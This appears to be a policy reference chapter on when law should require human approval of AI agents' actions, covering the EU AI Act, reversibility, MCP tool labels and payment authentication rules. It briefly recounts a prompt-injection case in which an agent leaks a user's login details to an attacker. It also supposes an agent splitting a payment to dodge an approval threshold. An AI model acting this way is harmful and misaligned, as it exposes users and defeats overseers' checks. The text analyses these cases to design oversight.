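American nuclear policy requires human involvement based on the action being taken, whatever system the military uses. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, enacted in December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions. A few weeks earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

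These commitments have limited legal force. Congress's statement of policy carries no penalty, and a later administration can replace a posture review. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal funding for AI that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

Nuclear use is also an unusually easy case for an action-based trigger, with three advantages that payments and deletions lack. Almost nobody would dispute that a launch is irreversible and high-stakes, each government controls its own weapons, and approval requests are so rare that approval fatigue is hardly a concern.

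Even here, the boundary becomes vague once the policy covers more than the launch itself. The 2022 review included actions critical to "informing" the President, presumably because software that misreads radar data could cause a disaster even if a human gives the final order. But there are thousands of steps between a sensor and the President, and it is hard to say which are critical. The wholesaler has a smaller version of this problem, since an employee who approves a payment after reading the agent's own summary of the invoice is making a decision the agent has already shaped.

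### The wholesaler's agent under each trigger

In the first case, the agent handles only stock, orders and suppliers' invoices, and the agent's own supplier has clearly excluded high-risk uses. The AI Act's oversight duty then covers none of the agent's risky actions, which are 12 daily payments, 25 messages to outsiders and three permanent deletions, regardless of the amounts involved. Other law may apply to some of these actions, and payment law has its own checks on who authorises a transfer, but the Act would let the agent empty the firm's account or archive without human oversight.

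Now suppose the wholesaler's supplier also offers the agent for screening job applicants, and the wholesaler uses it for that. Annex III covers placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The exemptions would be of little help, because the European Commission denies them to job-matching software whose recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. The whole agent becomes high-risk, so Article 14 requires that someone be able to monitor and interrupt it during all its actions, including its 880 daily reads, such as stock lookups, and its 80 reversible edits.

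The wholesaler could avoid most of this by running two separate agents. The Commission would leave genuinely separable components out of the classification if they don't contribute to the high-risk purpose, and counting printer paper contributes nothing to recruitment. The burden is also lighter than the 960 harmless calls suggest, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee those calls, not that they approve them. For the same reason, classifying the agent as high-risk wouldn't necessarily protect the payments.

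Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if the agent rejected applicants without human involvement. It could also apply to the invoice agent if the wholesaler let it refuse credit to a customer who is a sole trader. The Commission's draft would keep that credit check out of the AI Act's high-risk category if the software used only business data. The GDPR may still cover the check, because data about a sole trader's business can be personal data. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from stated exceptions, so both laws can apply to the same agent.

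| Rule | Trigger | Agent for stock, orders and invoices | Same agent also screens applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | System's intended purpose | No calls | All calls, but no approvals |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric match | No calls | No calls |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant, solely automated decision about a person | Possibly refusals of credit to sole traders | Also automatic rejections of applicants |
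| California's SB 947 | Decision to discipline or dismiss an employee | No calls | No calls, since hiring is outside the law |
| US nuclear policy | Use of nuclear weapons | No calls | No calls |
| Hypothetical action-based rule | Payment above 1,000 euros, message to a new recipient, permanent deletion | 11 approvals a day | 11, plus emails to new applicants |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. When the agent rejects an applicant, the tool call may only change a field from "open" to "closed" in the personnel software. Staff can undo that edit, so the action-based rule doesn't require approval for it. The rule requires approval only when the agent sends the rejection, and the approver sees a polite email with nothing wrong in it. The harm comes from the ranking, which the agent produced without taking any listed action.

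### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice because it was written before capable agents existed. Besides the stop button, they criticize the Act's accuracy requirement, which assumes that an output is either right or wrong. That hardly suits an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. They also criticize the Act's data rules, which assume a finite dataset that the provider can check before launch, whereas an agent keeps collecting information as it works.

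Gardhouse and Oueslati also find gaps in the duties the EU AI Act assigns. Model developers have to address misuse, but companies that build agents have only general cybersecurity duties, and the attacks listed in the Act don't include instructions hidden in a web page. The Act's fundamental rights assessment doesn't cover many private employers, and it happens periodically even though an agent's behaviour may change through use. They think Article 14, on human oversight, relies too much on human attention and too little on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

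That last point is slightly unfair, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Article 14 may also be more flexible than they suggest. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and it must match the system's autonomy. If an agent takes actions that nobody can undo, a stop button doesn't meet that aim, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the provider has to build in approval before those actions. But the article leaves this to interpretation. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards to settle how providers of autonomous agents can meet the oversight duty, and they want the EU's AI Office to issue guidance for developers of the most powerful models. They do not call for a general action-based rule.

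Such a rule would solve only some of the problems they describe. In one incident, an agent read a web page with hidden instructions, stole its user's login details and sent them to an attacker's server. Requiring approval before the agent sent data to a new recipient could have stopped the transfer, if the harness had recognised it as a message. The same approval would not stop an agent from distributing housing unfairly.

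Unfairness of this kind is the best reason to keep a system-based law. Suppose the wholesaler's agent screens 400 applicants for warehouse jobs and ranks those over 50 slightly lower each time. Someone approving the 300 rejections one by one would see one good candidate lose to another each time, because the pattern is visible only across the whole set. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the risk of perpetuating historical discrimination as a reason for classifying recruitment systems as high-risk. The Act's high-risk rules also require the provider to examine its data for bias, and an approval checkpoint cannot replace that examination.

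Errors in ordinary work can accumulate unnoticed too. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a preprint, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an agent whose every step has at least probability *p* of being correct if the earlier steps were. The chance that *n* consecutive steps are all correct is then at least *p* to the power of *n*. If *p* is 95%, an illustrative value, this minimum falls below 50% after 14 steps. They therefore recommend checks at intervals during a long task as well as before irreversible actions. An action-based rule requires only the checks before irreversible actions, so an agent could read and edit for hours in pursuit of the wrong goal before it reached one. Li and colleagues also point out that an agent's own records can't always reveal such drift, so an approver may need to look at the original invoice as well as the agent's account of it.

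Classifying a system before deployment also has practical advantages. The provider does it once, with time to consult a lawyer, and the result applies to every customer who uses the system as intended. Under an action-based rule, the harness has to classify each tool call immediately, 1,000 times a day at the wholesaler, and Zhong and colleagues showed how easily command filters get this wrong.

But a single classification suits an agent less well than it suits a CV scanner, because one instruction can change what the agent is used for. Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If a manager at the wholesaler asks an agent sold only for invoices to shortlist job applicants, the firm may have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system without anyone noticing. An action-based trigger works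 better when uses change like this, because a payment of 5,000 euros is the same action whatever the agent was originally for.

Better standards could improve the oversight of recruitment agents, but they would not apply to an agent that only pays suppliers. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas, none of which covers ordinary business payments. The EU would have to pass new legislation to require approval for agents' payments or deletions in every sector.

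## How can a rule define an irreversible or high-stakes action?

A law requiring approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions would have to define them, and it couldn't do so by the name of the tool an agent calls alone, because the same delete command is harmless if the file has a backup but irreversible if it is the only copy. A workable definition would probably list a few kinds of action, require approval for any kind the deployer has not classified, and exempt actions the deployer can show it is able to undo.

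### The same command can be harmless or final

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". It treats an action as fully restorable only if someone saved the complete earlier state, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent deletes a price list that the firm backs up every night. Staff can restore last night's version but not this morning's edits, and if only the IT department can open the backups, the agent can't repair its mistake. If the agent deletes the only copy of a price list, the tool call looks the same, but staff have to rebuild the list from old invoices.

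An agent that emails the wrong customer can delete the message from the firm's outbox, but this makes no difference to a customer who has already read it. Retracting an offer has the same weakness. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer does not undo what the supplier did in response.

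Revoking an access permission doesn't undo what someone did while they had it. If the agent lets a contractor into the customer database by mistake, an employee can revoke the permission in seconds, but the contractor keeps any records he has already downloaded. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in their second most severe class, "hard to recover".

Besides completeness, speed and cost, reversibility therefore has a fourth part, which is whose cooperation it takes:

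| Action | Share recoverable | Time | Cost | Whose cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file with a nightly backup | All but today's edits | Minutes or hours | Low | Perhaps the IT department |
| Deleting the only copy | None, unless staff can rebuild it | Days | High | Anyone who holds the original information |
| Emailing a confidential file to the wrong customer | Little or none | Unclear | An apology, perhaps a legal claim | The customer |
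| Giving a contractor access by mistake | The permission, but not copied data | Seconds | Almost none | The contractor, to delete copies |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an irreversible action as one for which no compensating action exists or for which compensation is prohibitively expensive. This definition takes account of cost but leaves open who decides what is prohibitive.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the second writer's work, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row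 that someone else had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A definition based only on restoring the earlier state would count that as a success.

### When is approval worth its cost?

Reversibility and stakes have to be weighed together, and the following test, which is this reference's own, is one way to do it. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
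- *q* is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes through and nobody undoes anything.
- *r* is the share of that loss that the deployer can recover.
- *k* is the cost of undoing the action.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay.

A wrong action that goes through costs (1 − *r*) × *L*, the part nobody can recover, plus *k*. Without review, the expected loss is *p* times that sum. A reviewer removes a fraction *q* of the expected loss and costs *c* every time, whether the action is wrong or not. Approval therefore pays if

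*p* × *q* × [(1 − *r*) × *L* + *k*] > *c*

Suppose an agent gets 1% of a certain type of action wrong, and a reviewer stops 60% of those mistakes. Each mistake could lose 5,000 euros, and each review costs 1 euro. If nothing is recoverable and nobody spends money trying, approval saves an average of 1% × 60% × 5,000 = 30 euros per action. If 98% of the loss is recoverable and undoing the action costs 10 euros, a mistake costs 100 + 10 = 110 euros. Approval then saves an average of 0.66 euros per action, which is less than the cost of the review. The 1% and the 60% are assumptions, and the 60% in particular needs evidence from real reviewers.

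Under the same assumptions, approval is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about 167 euros after any recovery. The threshold is therefore about 167 euros for an unrecoverable payment and about 7,830 euros for one that is 98% recoverable at a cost of 10 euros. The wholesaler's threshold of 1,000 euros makes sense for unrecoverable payments only if its agent gets about one in 600 wrong.

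Joining the two conditions, irreversible and high-stakes, with either "and" or "or" gives the wrong result for some actions. Emptying the spam folder is irreversible, so a rule using "or" would require approval even if the possible loss is 2 euros and approval saves about one cent. A rule using "and" would let the transfer between the firm's own accounts go ahead without approval, because the money can be moved back. But if the transfer causes a missed payroll that costs 20,000 euros, and moving the money back averts only half of that loss, approval would save about 60 euros.

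The four parts of reversibility fit into the formula. Slow recovery lowers *r* because some of the harm happens in the meantime. When recovery depends on others, *r* is an average. For example, if the recipient's bank returns the whole sum in half of all cases and nothing in the rest, *r* is 50%. If undoing a mistake costs more than it would recover, the deployer should leave the mistake alone, so the loss is *L*.

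Stakes are harder to measure than reversibility, except for payments, where the amount is a reasonable guide to *L*. Nothing comparable exists for a message. *L* must also include harm to third parties. If a false article would cost its publisher 100 euros and the person it attacks 5,000, a check saves the publisher 0.60 euros on average and saves the two of them together 30.60. A publisher that considers only its own costs would skip a 1-euro check, even though the check would save the two of them far more than that.

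No harness could estimate all six quantities for each tool call. The formula is more useful to the people who write the rule or set a firm's thresholds, because to use it they have to state how often they think the agent is wrong.

### Good actions that the reviewer blocks

A reviewer may also refuse correct actions. If this happens to a fraction *b* of them and each refusal loses value *V*, the right side of the test becomes *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *V*. Suppose the reviewer refuses 2% of correct payments and each refusal costs 50 euros in late fees and phone calls. The cost of approval doubles to about 2 euros per payment, and the threshold for unrecoverable payments rises from 167 to 332 euros. If each refusal instead costs 500 euros because the unpaid supplier stops deliveries, the threshold is about 1,820 euros.

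*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software blocks actions because they are hard to reverse. Before each tool call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores that sequence from 0 to 1. A cancellation with a fee scores lower than a free one, and the weakest step determines the whole sequence's score. In the main experiment, the program refused any call that scored below 0.8.

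They tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models improved on airline tasks, where a small Llama model's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47. But the score of the strongest model on those tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and another model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

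The inequality may explain these results. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for the program to block, but it loses just as much when the program blocks a correct action. Kang and colleagues mention a similar interpretation but say they have not established it. Their results probably overstate how much a human checkpoint would hurt performance, because no person could overrule the program's refusals. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

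### A list or a general standard?

Legislators could write the trigger as a rule that lists specific actions, such as payments above 10,000 euros and permanent deletions, or as a general standard, such as any action whose harm would be serious and hard to repair. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard much of its content afterwards. For example, a speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The speed limit takes more work to write because someone first has to find out which speed is dangerous, but the ban takes more work every time a driver has to interpret it or a judge has to apply it. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to take less work overall for frequent conduct, and standards for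 conduct that is rare or varies a lot.

By this reasoning, rules should govern most of an agent's work, because the harness makes the same kinds of tool call many times a day. If the law contains only a standard, every deployer pays separately to translate it into a list of tool calls.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility, but defines neither term. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run with a notification to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. Customers have to classify actions themselves and encode the result in machine-readable policies. A medium-risk action that nobody can undo fits both the notification and approval tiers, so two careful customers could treat it differently.

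People who apply a detailed standard may disagree even when they know it well. Sufi classified 148 tools from a sample of the registry that he and Waghmare had built. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were more severe. The registry listed 31 tools in the sample as fully restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two. These figures aren't an error rate, because he mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested and the sample had a much larger share of borderline tools than the whole registry. Still, they suggest that strangers would have trouble applying a five-class standard consistently.

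A simpler question seems to produce more agreement. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models only whether a tool was destructive, which included deleting data, sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. Two people checked a sample of the answers and agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. The models had called the other five destructive, but the people considered their actions reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

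Lists go out of date as new tools appear, and they can be evaded, for instance by splitting a payment. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common design that addresses at least the first problem. The harness refuses everything on one list, allows everything on another, and sends the rest to a person, so it treats unfamiliar actions with caution, as under IMDA's default. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

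Exceptions to such a default should specify which actions are safe, rather than exempt any action that shows no sign of danger. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data. A filter might allow the command, even though it can call a function that changes the database.

A law could combine these approaches by listing a few actions that always need approval, imposing a duty to hold back unclassified actions, and setting a general standard for the rare cases that both miss. A regulator would apply the standard afterwards, when it knows what happened. This would fit Kaplow's division fairly well, since the harness would follow fixed instructions and only unusual cases would require judgement.

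### Why tool labels are only hints

It would be convenient if each tool came with a reliable label, and a partial system exists. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, which programs called servers provide. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, explains the four yes-or-no labels that a server's developer can attach to a tool:

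- read-only, if it changes nothing;
- destructive, if its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it;
- idempotent, if repeating the same call has no further effect;
- open-world, if it deals with outside entities, such as websites.

An application can use the labels to decide when to ask the user. For example, it might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as one that may make destructive changes.

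The labels are only hints because nothing verifies them. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even though it deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, advises never basing decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. Honest developers can also mislabel tools by mistake. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, and recommends that developers explicitly disclose any behaviour that changes data.

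Even an accurate label of a tool as destructive or non-destructive may not show whether its actions can be reversed. A developer could honestly label an email tool non-destructive because it only adds a message, but a sent email is hard to take back. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin might count as destructive, although users can restore the files.

"Read-only" has a similar gap, because an agent can leak data by opening a web page whose address contains it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model to see which steps different policies would have stopped for approval. A policy that distinguished reading from writing stopped the harmful step in 18 of the 29 successful attacks they could trace to a single action. A policy that also treated web requests as possible leaks, once the agent had read some data, stopped all 29 and added only nine approval requests to the 1,895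 in the harmless runs.

Many tools have no useful label. In a census of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers, Trofimov and Novikov found at least one label on 74%, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled every one. Without that publisher, the share was 53%. The "destructive" label applies only to tools that can change things, and only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful value for it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) analyzed a smaller collection and found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

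A rule could still use the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 popular open-source applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person to approve the tool's use. If every application asked before using any tool without a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label, that share would fall to 5.4%. Users would also get many more unnecessary requests. For tools that had looked suspicious but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count pairs of tools and applications, so they don't measure how many requests a user would see in a day. Still, accurate labels seem to matter mostly for reducing approval fatigue, since asking by default would already catch most destructive tools.

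### Agents that click through ordinary screens

Some agents look at the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard instead of calling a payment or email tool. The harness then receives a click at a certain position instead of a request to pay 1,450 euros. A click on "Confirm" may save a draft, place a large order or close an account. The harness can read the words around the button, but whoever runs the website chose those words, and the effect happens on a computer that the deployer doesn't control.

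The closest measurements concern closing a browser tab. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. The same action can therefore be reversible on one page and irreversible on another, for reasons that aren't visible on the screen. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that Safari is worse at restoring text.

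A rule could require deployers to use a named tool, such as a bank's payment interface, for listed actions wherever one exists. Where none exists, the harness could require approval before any click on a checkout page or on a "send" button. This would miss buttons with unusual names. It would also produce false alarms, so screen-based agents would probably need more approvals for the same work.

### Making actions reversible instead

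A deployer can often avoid needing approval by raising *r*. The simplest method is soft deletion, in which the system hides a record and erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. If the wholesaler's software worked this way, its agent's three daily deletions would no longer be permanent, and the firm's 11 daily approvals would fall to eight. The agent must not be able to erase hidden records itself, or it could delete permanently in two steps.

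Staging goes further by keeping all changes provisional, as in the file system that Zhong and colleagues built. The agent sees the files as if its changes were in place and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but only the user can make the changes final. On the 112 routine tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with this system and 0.9 times without it.

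That comparison slightly favors staging, because it counts permission requests during the task but not the final review. The review matters because the agent can misjudge a side effect. In one test with hidden side effects, a script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of the job. Staging replaces many small approvals with one large one, which helps only if the user reads the changes before approving them.

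Automatic backups made much less difference in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, where they removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in the harmless runs. Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the system saved a copy before an agent added text to a private file, so the edit no longer needed approval. The simulated backups covered only these additions, and many of the recorded tasks were customer service, where the agent changes bookings and orders.

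Some bookings and purchases have a provisional version. Trofimov and Novikov describe quotes, which let an agent see a price without committing to it, and holds, which expire if nobody confirms them. An agent could hold a hotel room while an employee checks the budget. But the hotel has to offer holds, and the agent has to know when they expire. MCP's standard labels can't express an expiry time.

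Delayed sending works for messages, but it protects less than it seems to. Suppose the wholesaler's emails wait ten minutes in the outbox, where any employee can cancel them. If the agent gets 1% of its emails wrong, a wrong one costs 5,000 euros and somebody notices 10% of the wrong ones in time, the delay saves 5 euros per email. Approval would save 29 euros per email after the cost of the review, because somebody has to check each email before it is sent, whereas a delayed email goes out even if nobody has looked at it. A delay is a good substitute for approval when the likely loss is too small to justify a reviewer's time, but a poor one when the email contains a confidential file.

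Some effects can't be undone by any of these methods. An agent that has read a password can't unread it, so Zhong and colleagues' system still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

A law that exempts reversible actions must define what counts as proof that an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's conditions are a good starting point, since a backup counts only if the system confirms it before the action. A legal exemption should also require that the deployer can restore the data without erasing later work, and that it keeps the backup long enough for someone to notice the mistake. In the reports from Zhong and colleagues that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% had still not noticed. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people rarely report damage they haven't found. A recycle bin that empties after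 24 hours would therefore delete many files too soon, and 30 days is a more sensible minimum.

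## How do payment rules decide which transactions need a person's approval?

Under payment rules, whether a transaction needs the payer's authentication depends mostly on its amount. Small payments may go through without it, large ones require it, and a limit on the running total triggers it after a series of small ones. These rules are the most developed kind of action-based trigger. But lawmakers wrote them to stop thieves, so the required checks mainly establish who is paying. A firm's agent may be able to pass those checks without anyone looking at the payment.

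### What a payer must do in the EU

Strong customer authentication is the EU's procedure for confirming that an account holder, and not a thief, is making an electronic payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the details. For an online purchase of 80 euros, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. The shop sends the payment request to the payer's bank.
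2. The bank checks whether an exemption applies. Exemptions are optional, so it may ask for authentication anyway.
3. If it asks, the payer sees the amount and the payee.
4. The payer provides at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a registered phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.
5. This produces a code that works once, and only for that amount and payee. The bank then makes the payment.

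After at most five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block the action, at least temporarily.

These rules don't strictly require a person at the moment of payment. An agent could hold both a password and the digital key that identifies a device, and so provide two of the three kinds of proof. Banks must guard against disclosure of credentials to unauthorised parties, and their terms may forbid sharing credentials with software, but a firm might well regard its own agent as authorised. A rule on agents would therefore have to require a person to complete the approval on a device the agent can't control.

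### Small payments and the counters behind them

A bank may skip authentication for small payments, but only until a counter reaches its limit. The counter restarts when the payer next authenticates.

| | Contactless payment in a shop | Online or other remote payment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each payment | 50 euros | 30 euros |
| Counter by amount | 150 euros in earlier payments | 100 euros in earlier payments |
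| Counter by number | Five payments | Five earlier payments |
| Most a thief could spend, counting by amount | 200 euros | 130 euros |
| Most a thief could spend, counting by number | 250 euros | 180 euros |

The last two rows follow from reading the text literally. The amount counter includes only earlier payments, so someone who finds a card could spend 150 euros in a few shops and another 50 in the next before the bank had to ask for a PIN.

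The regulation's wording shows how such a rule can be misread when it is turned into software. It gives the limit per payment, then "and" the total, then "or" the number of payments. Code that followed the usual order of logical operations would exempt a payment of any size as long as it was among the first five. The sensible reading is that the limit per payment always applies, and the bank also applies either the limit on the total or the limit on the number of payments.

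Other exemptions depend on the payee instead of the amount. Once a payer has authenticated to add a supplier to a list of trusted payees, the bank may skip authentication for later payments to that supplier. It may also skip authentication for repeated identical payments to one payee, after the first, and for transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. None of these exemptions has a maximum amount, so the wholesaler's agent could move 200,000 euros from the payroll account to another of the wholesaler's accounts at that bank without authentication. A further exemption depends partly on the payment provider's fraud rate.

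The exemption most relevant to the wholesaler covers payment processes available only to businesses, such as a direct connection between a firm's accounting software and its bank. Banks may skip authentication for these processes if the national authority is satisfied that they are at least as secure as the law requires. If the wholesaler's agent pays through such a connection, EU authentication rules may not require a person to approve a transfer of 40,000 euros. Any human check would come from the firm's own settings or its contract with the bank.

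### The new EU payment law

The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation and a new directive. *Two EU sites, two clocks*, by the payments specialist Berryman (2026), reports that the Council adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to approve them before they could become law. Dnews' *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης* (2026), a Greek news report, said the final vote was expected to begin on 14 December and the committee's negotiators had recommended approval without changes. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian newswire report, the regulation's measures would apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. The first measures would therefore apply in mid-2028 at the earliest.

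The new regulation would do more about two errors that an amount limit misses. It would require more kinds of transfer to be checked for a match between the payee's name and account number, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). That could catch an agent paying the right amount to the wrong account. The regulation would also make banks refund consumers tricked into paying by a fraudster impersonating the bank, provided they report it promptly to the bank and the police and were not grossly negligent. Such a payer may have authenticated the transfer correctly and still been deceived, so legislators no longer treat authentication as conclusive.

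### India's limit on recurring payments

In India, a customer who sets up a subscription or other recurring payment must complete an additional authentication step, typically by entering a one-time password. Later charges require this step only if they exceed a limit set by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The customer's bank must also send a notice at least 24 hours before a charge, and the customer can then refuse it.

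The Reserve Bank started with a limit of 2,000 rupees in 2019, then raised it to 5,000 in January 2021 and 15,000 (roughly 150 euros) in June 2022. In December 2023 it set a separate limit of 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills, where large regular payments are common. The first limits were evidently too low. When the rules took full effect in October 2021, many subscription payments failed because banks and merchants had not set up the new process in time. Requiring approval for agents' actions could cause the same disruption if the requirement began before the software was ready.

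Unlike the EU's exemption for recurring payments, India's approach works when the amount varies, which makes it better suited to an agent in that respect. The customer can set a maximum for each charge, and the central bank's limit also applies. The notice adds an easy second check on small charges, though it only helps if the customer reads it.

### Two people for large transfers

Many companies require two employees to authorise a large transfer. One enters the payment, and the bank's software holds it until the other approves it from a separate login. The company usually agrees the threshold with its bank, which might accept one signature for payments up to 10,000 euros and require two above that. The FSB's draft listed this kind of dual authorisation among its options for AI agents.

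If an AI agent enters a payment and one employee approves it, the firm can claim that two parties were involved, although only one person has looked at it. A rule meant to require two people should state this explicitly.

Adding approvers also helps less if they all misunderstand the same screen. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about 7.8 million dollars in interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders, but sent them almost 900 million dollars of its own money. Three people had approved the transfer, all wrongly believing that their settings would keep the principal inside the bank. Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars, and Citibank needed an appeal court ruling in 2022 to establish its right to the money. A second approver for an agent's payment should therefore work from the invoice rather than the first approver's screen.

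### Why a threshold invites splitting

Any limit on the size of a payment gives people a reason to split it into smaller ones. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and some customers respond by depositing $9,000 at a time. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in 1986, with a sentence of up to five years. The law applies even if the customer earned the money legally.

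Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino 160,000 dollars. When he brought 100,000 dollars in cash, the casino told him it would have to report the payment, so he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under 10,000 dollars each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the customer meant to avoid the report.

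That condition makes the offence a poor model for agents. If an agent's payment of 5,000 euros is held for approval, the agent may try smaller amounts because its goal is to pay the invoice. Nobody at the firm would have intended to avoid the check, and it would be odd to try to prove a purpose in software. American law also has a mechanical rule that suits agents better. A bank must add up a person's cash transactions on the same business day if it knows that they belong together. This doesn't catch someone who deposits 9,000 dollars every day for a week, so banking law needs the offence as well. A rule for agents could combine an automatic total with a ban on deployers instructing their agents to split payments.

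### A 5,000 euro invoice in six parts

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has to pay an invoice of 5,000 euros, and any payment above 1,000 euros needs approval. The agent splits the invoice into six payments of about 833 euros each. Each is below the limit, so nobody reviews any of them.

Payment rules can also include a cumulative cap, which limits the total of many small payments over a period. In this example, the cap is 2,000 euros per payee in any 30 days.

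| Part | Total paid or requested | Limit per payment only | With the cumulative cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 833.33 euros | Goes through | Goes through |
| 2 | 1,666.66 euros | Goes through | Goes through |
| 3 | 2,499.99 euros | Goes through | Needs approval |
| 4 to 6 | 5,000.00 euros | Go through | Need approval |

If the invoice is fraudulent and an employee refuses the third payment, the firm loses 1,666.66 euros instead of 5,000. The cap doesn't stop the first two payments, but it limits what one payee can receive without review. The employee needs to see the running total and the invoice, because a request for 833.33 euros looks routine on its own.

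The cap also holds up legitimate payments. If a courier invoices 450 euros every Monday, the fifth invoice brings the 30-day total to 2,250 euros, so that invoice and every weekly one after it need approval. A supplier's three instalments of 900 euros need no approval if they are paid monthly, but the third does if they are paid ten days apart.

Restarting the counter after each approval, as EU rules do for card payments, would mean that only one in five of the courier's invoices needed approval. But it would weaken the protection against splitting payments. If an employee approved the third part of the 5,000 euros without noticing the pattern, the fourth and fifth parts would go through without review. A better exception would let an employee approve a higher cap for the courier, based on its contract.

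A patient or well-organised fraudster can get around the cap too. Sending two parts a month would complete the payment in about nine weeks, and sending six parts to six different accounts would never reach a limit per payee. A daily cap across all payees would catch the second method, but the wholesaler makes nine payments below 1,000 euros on an ordinary day. If they average 300 euros, they total 2,700, and a cap low enough to catch another 5,000 would probably also interrupt payments on the busy days at the end of the month. The firm could instead add up everything it pays against one invoice, whichever account receives it, as long as the invoice number comes from its accounting system and not from the agent.

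### Can a person approve a purchase in advance?

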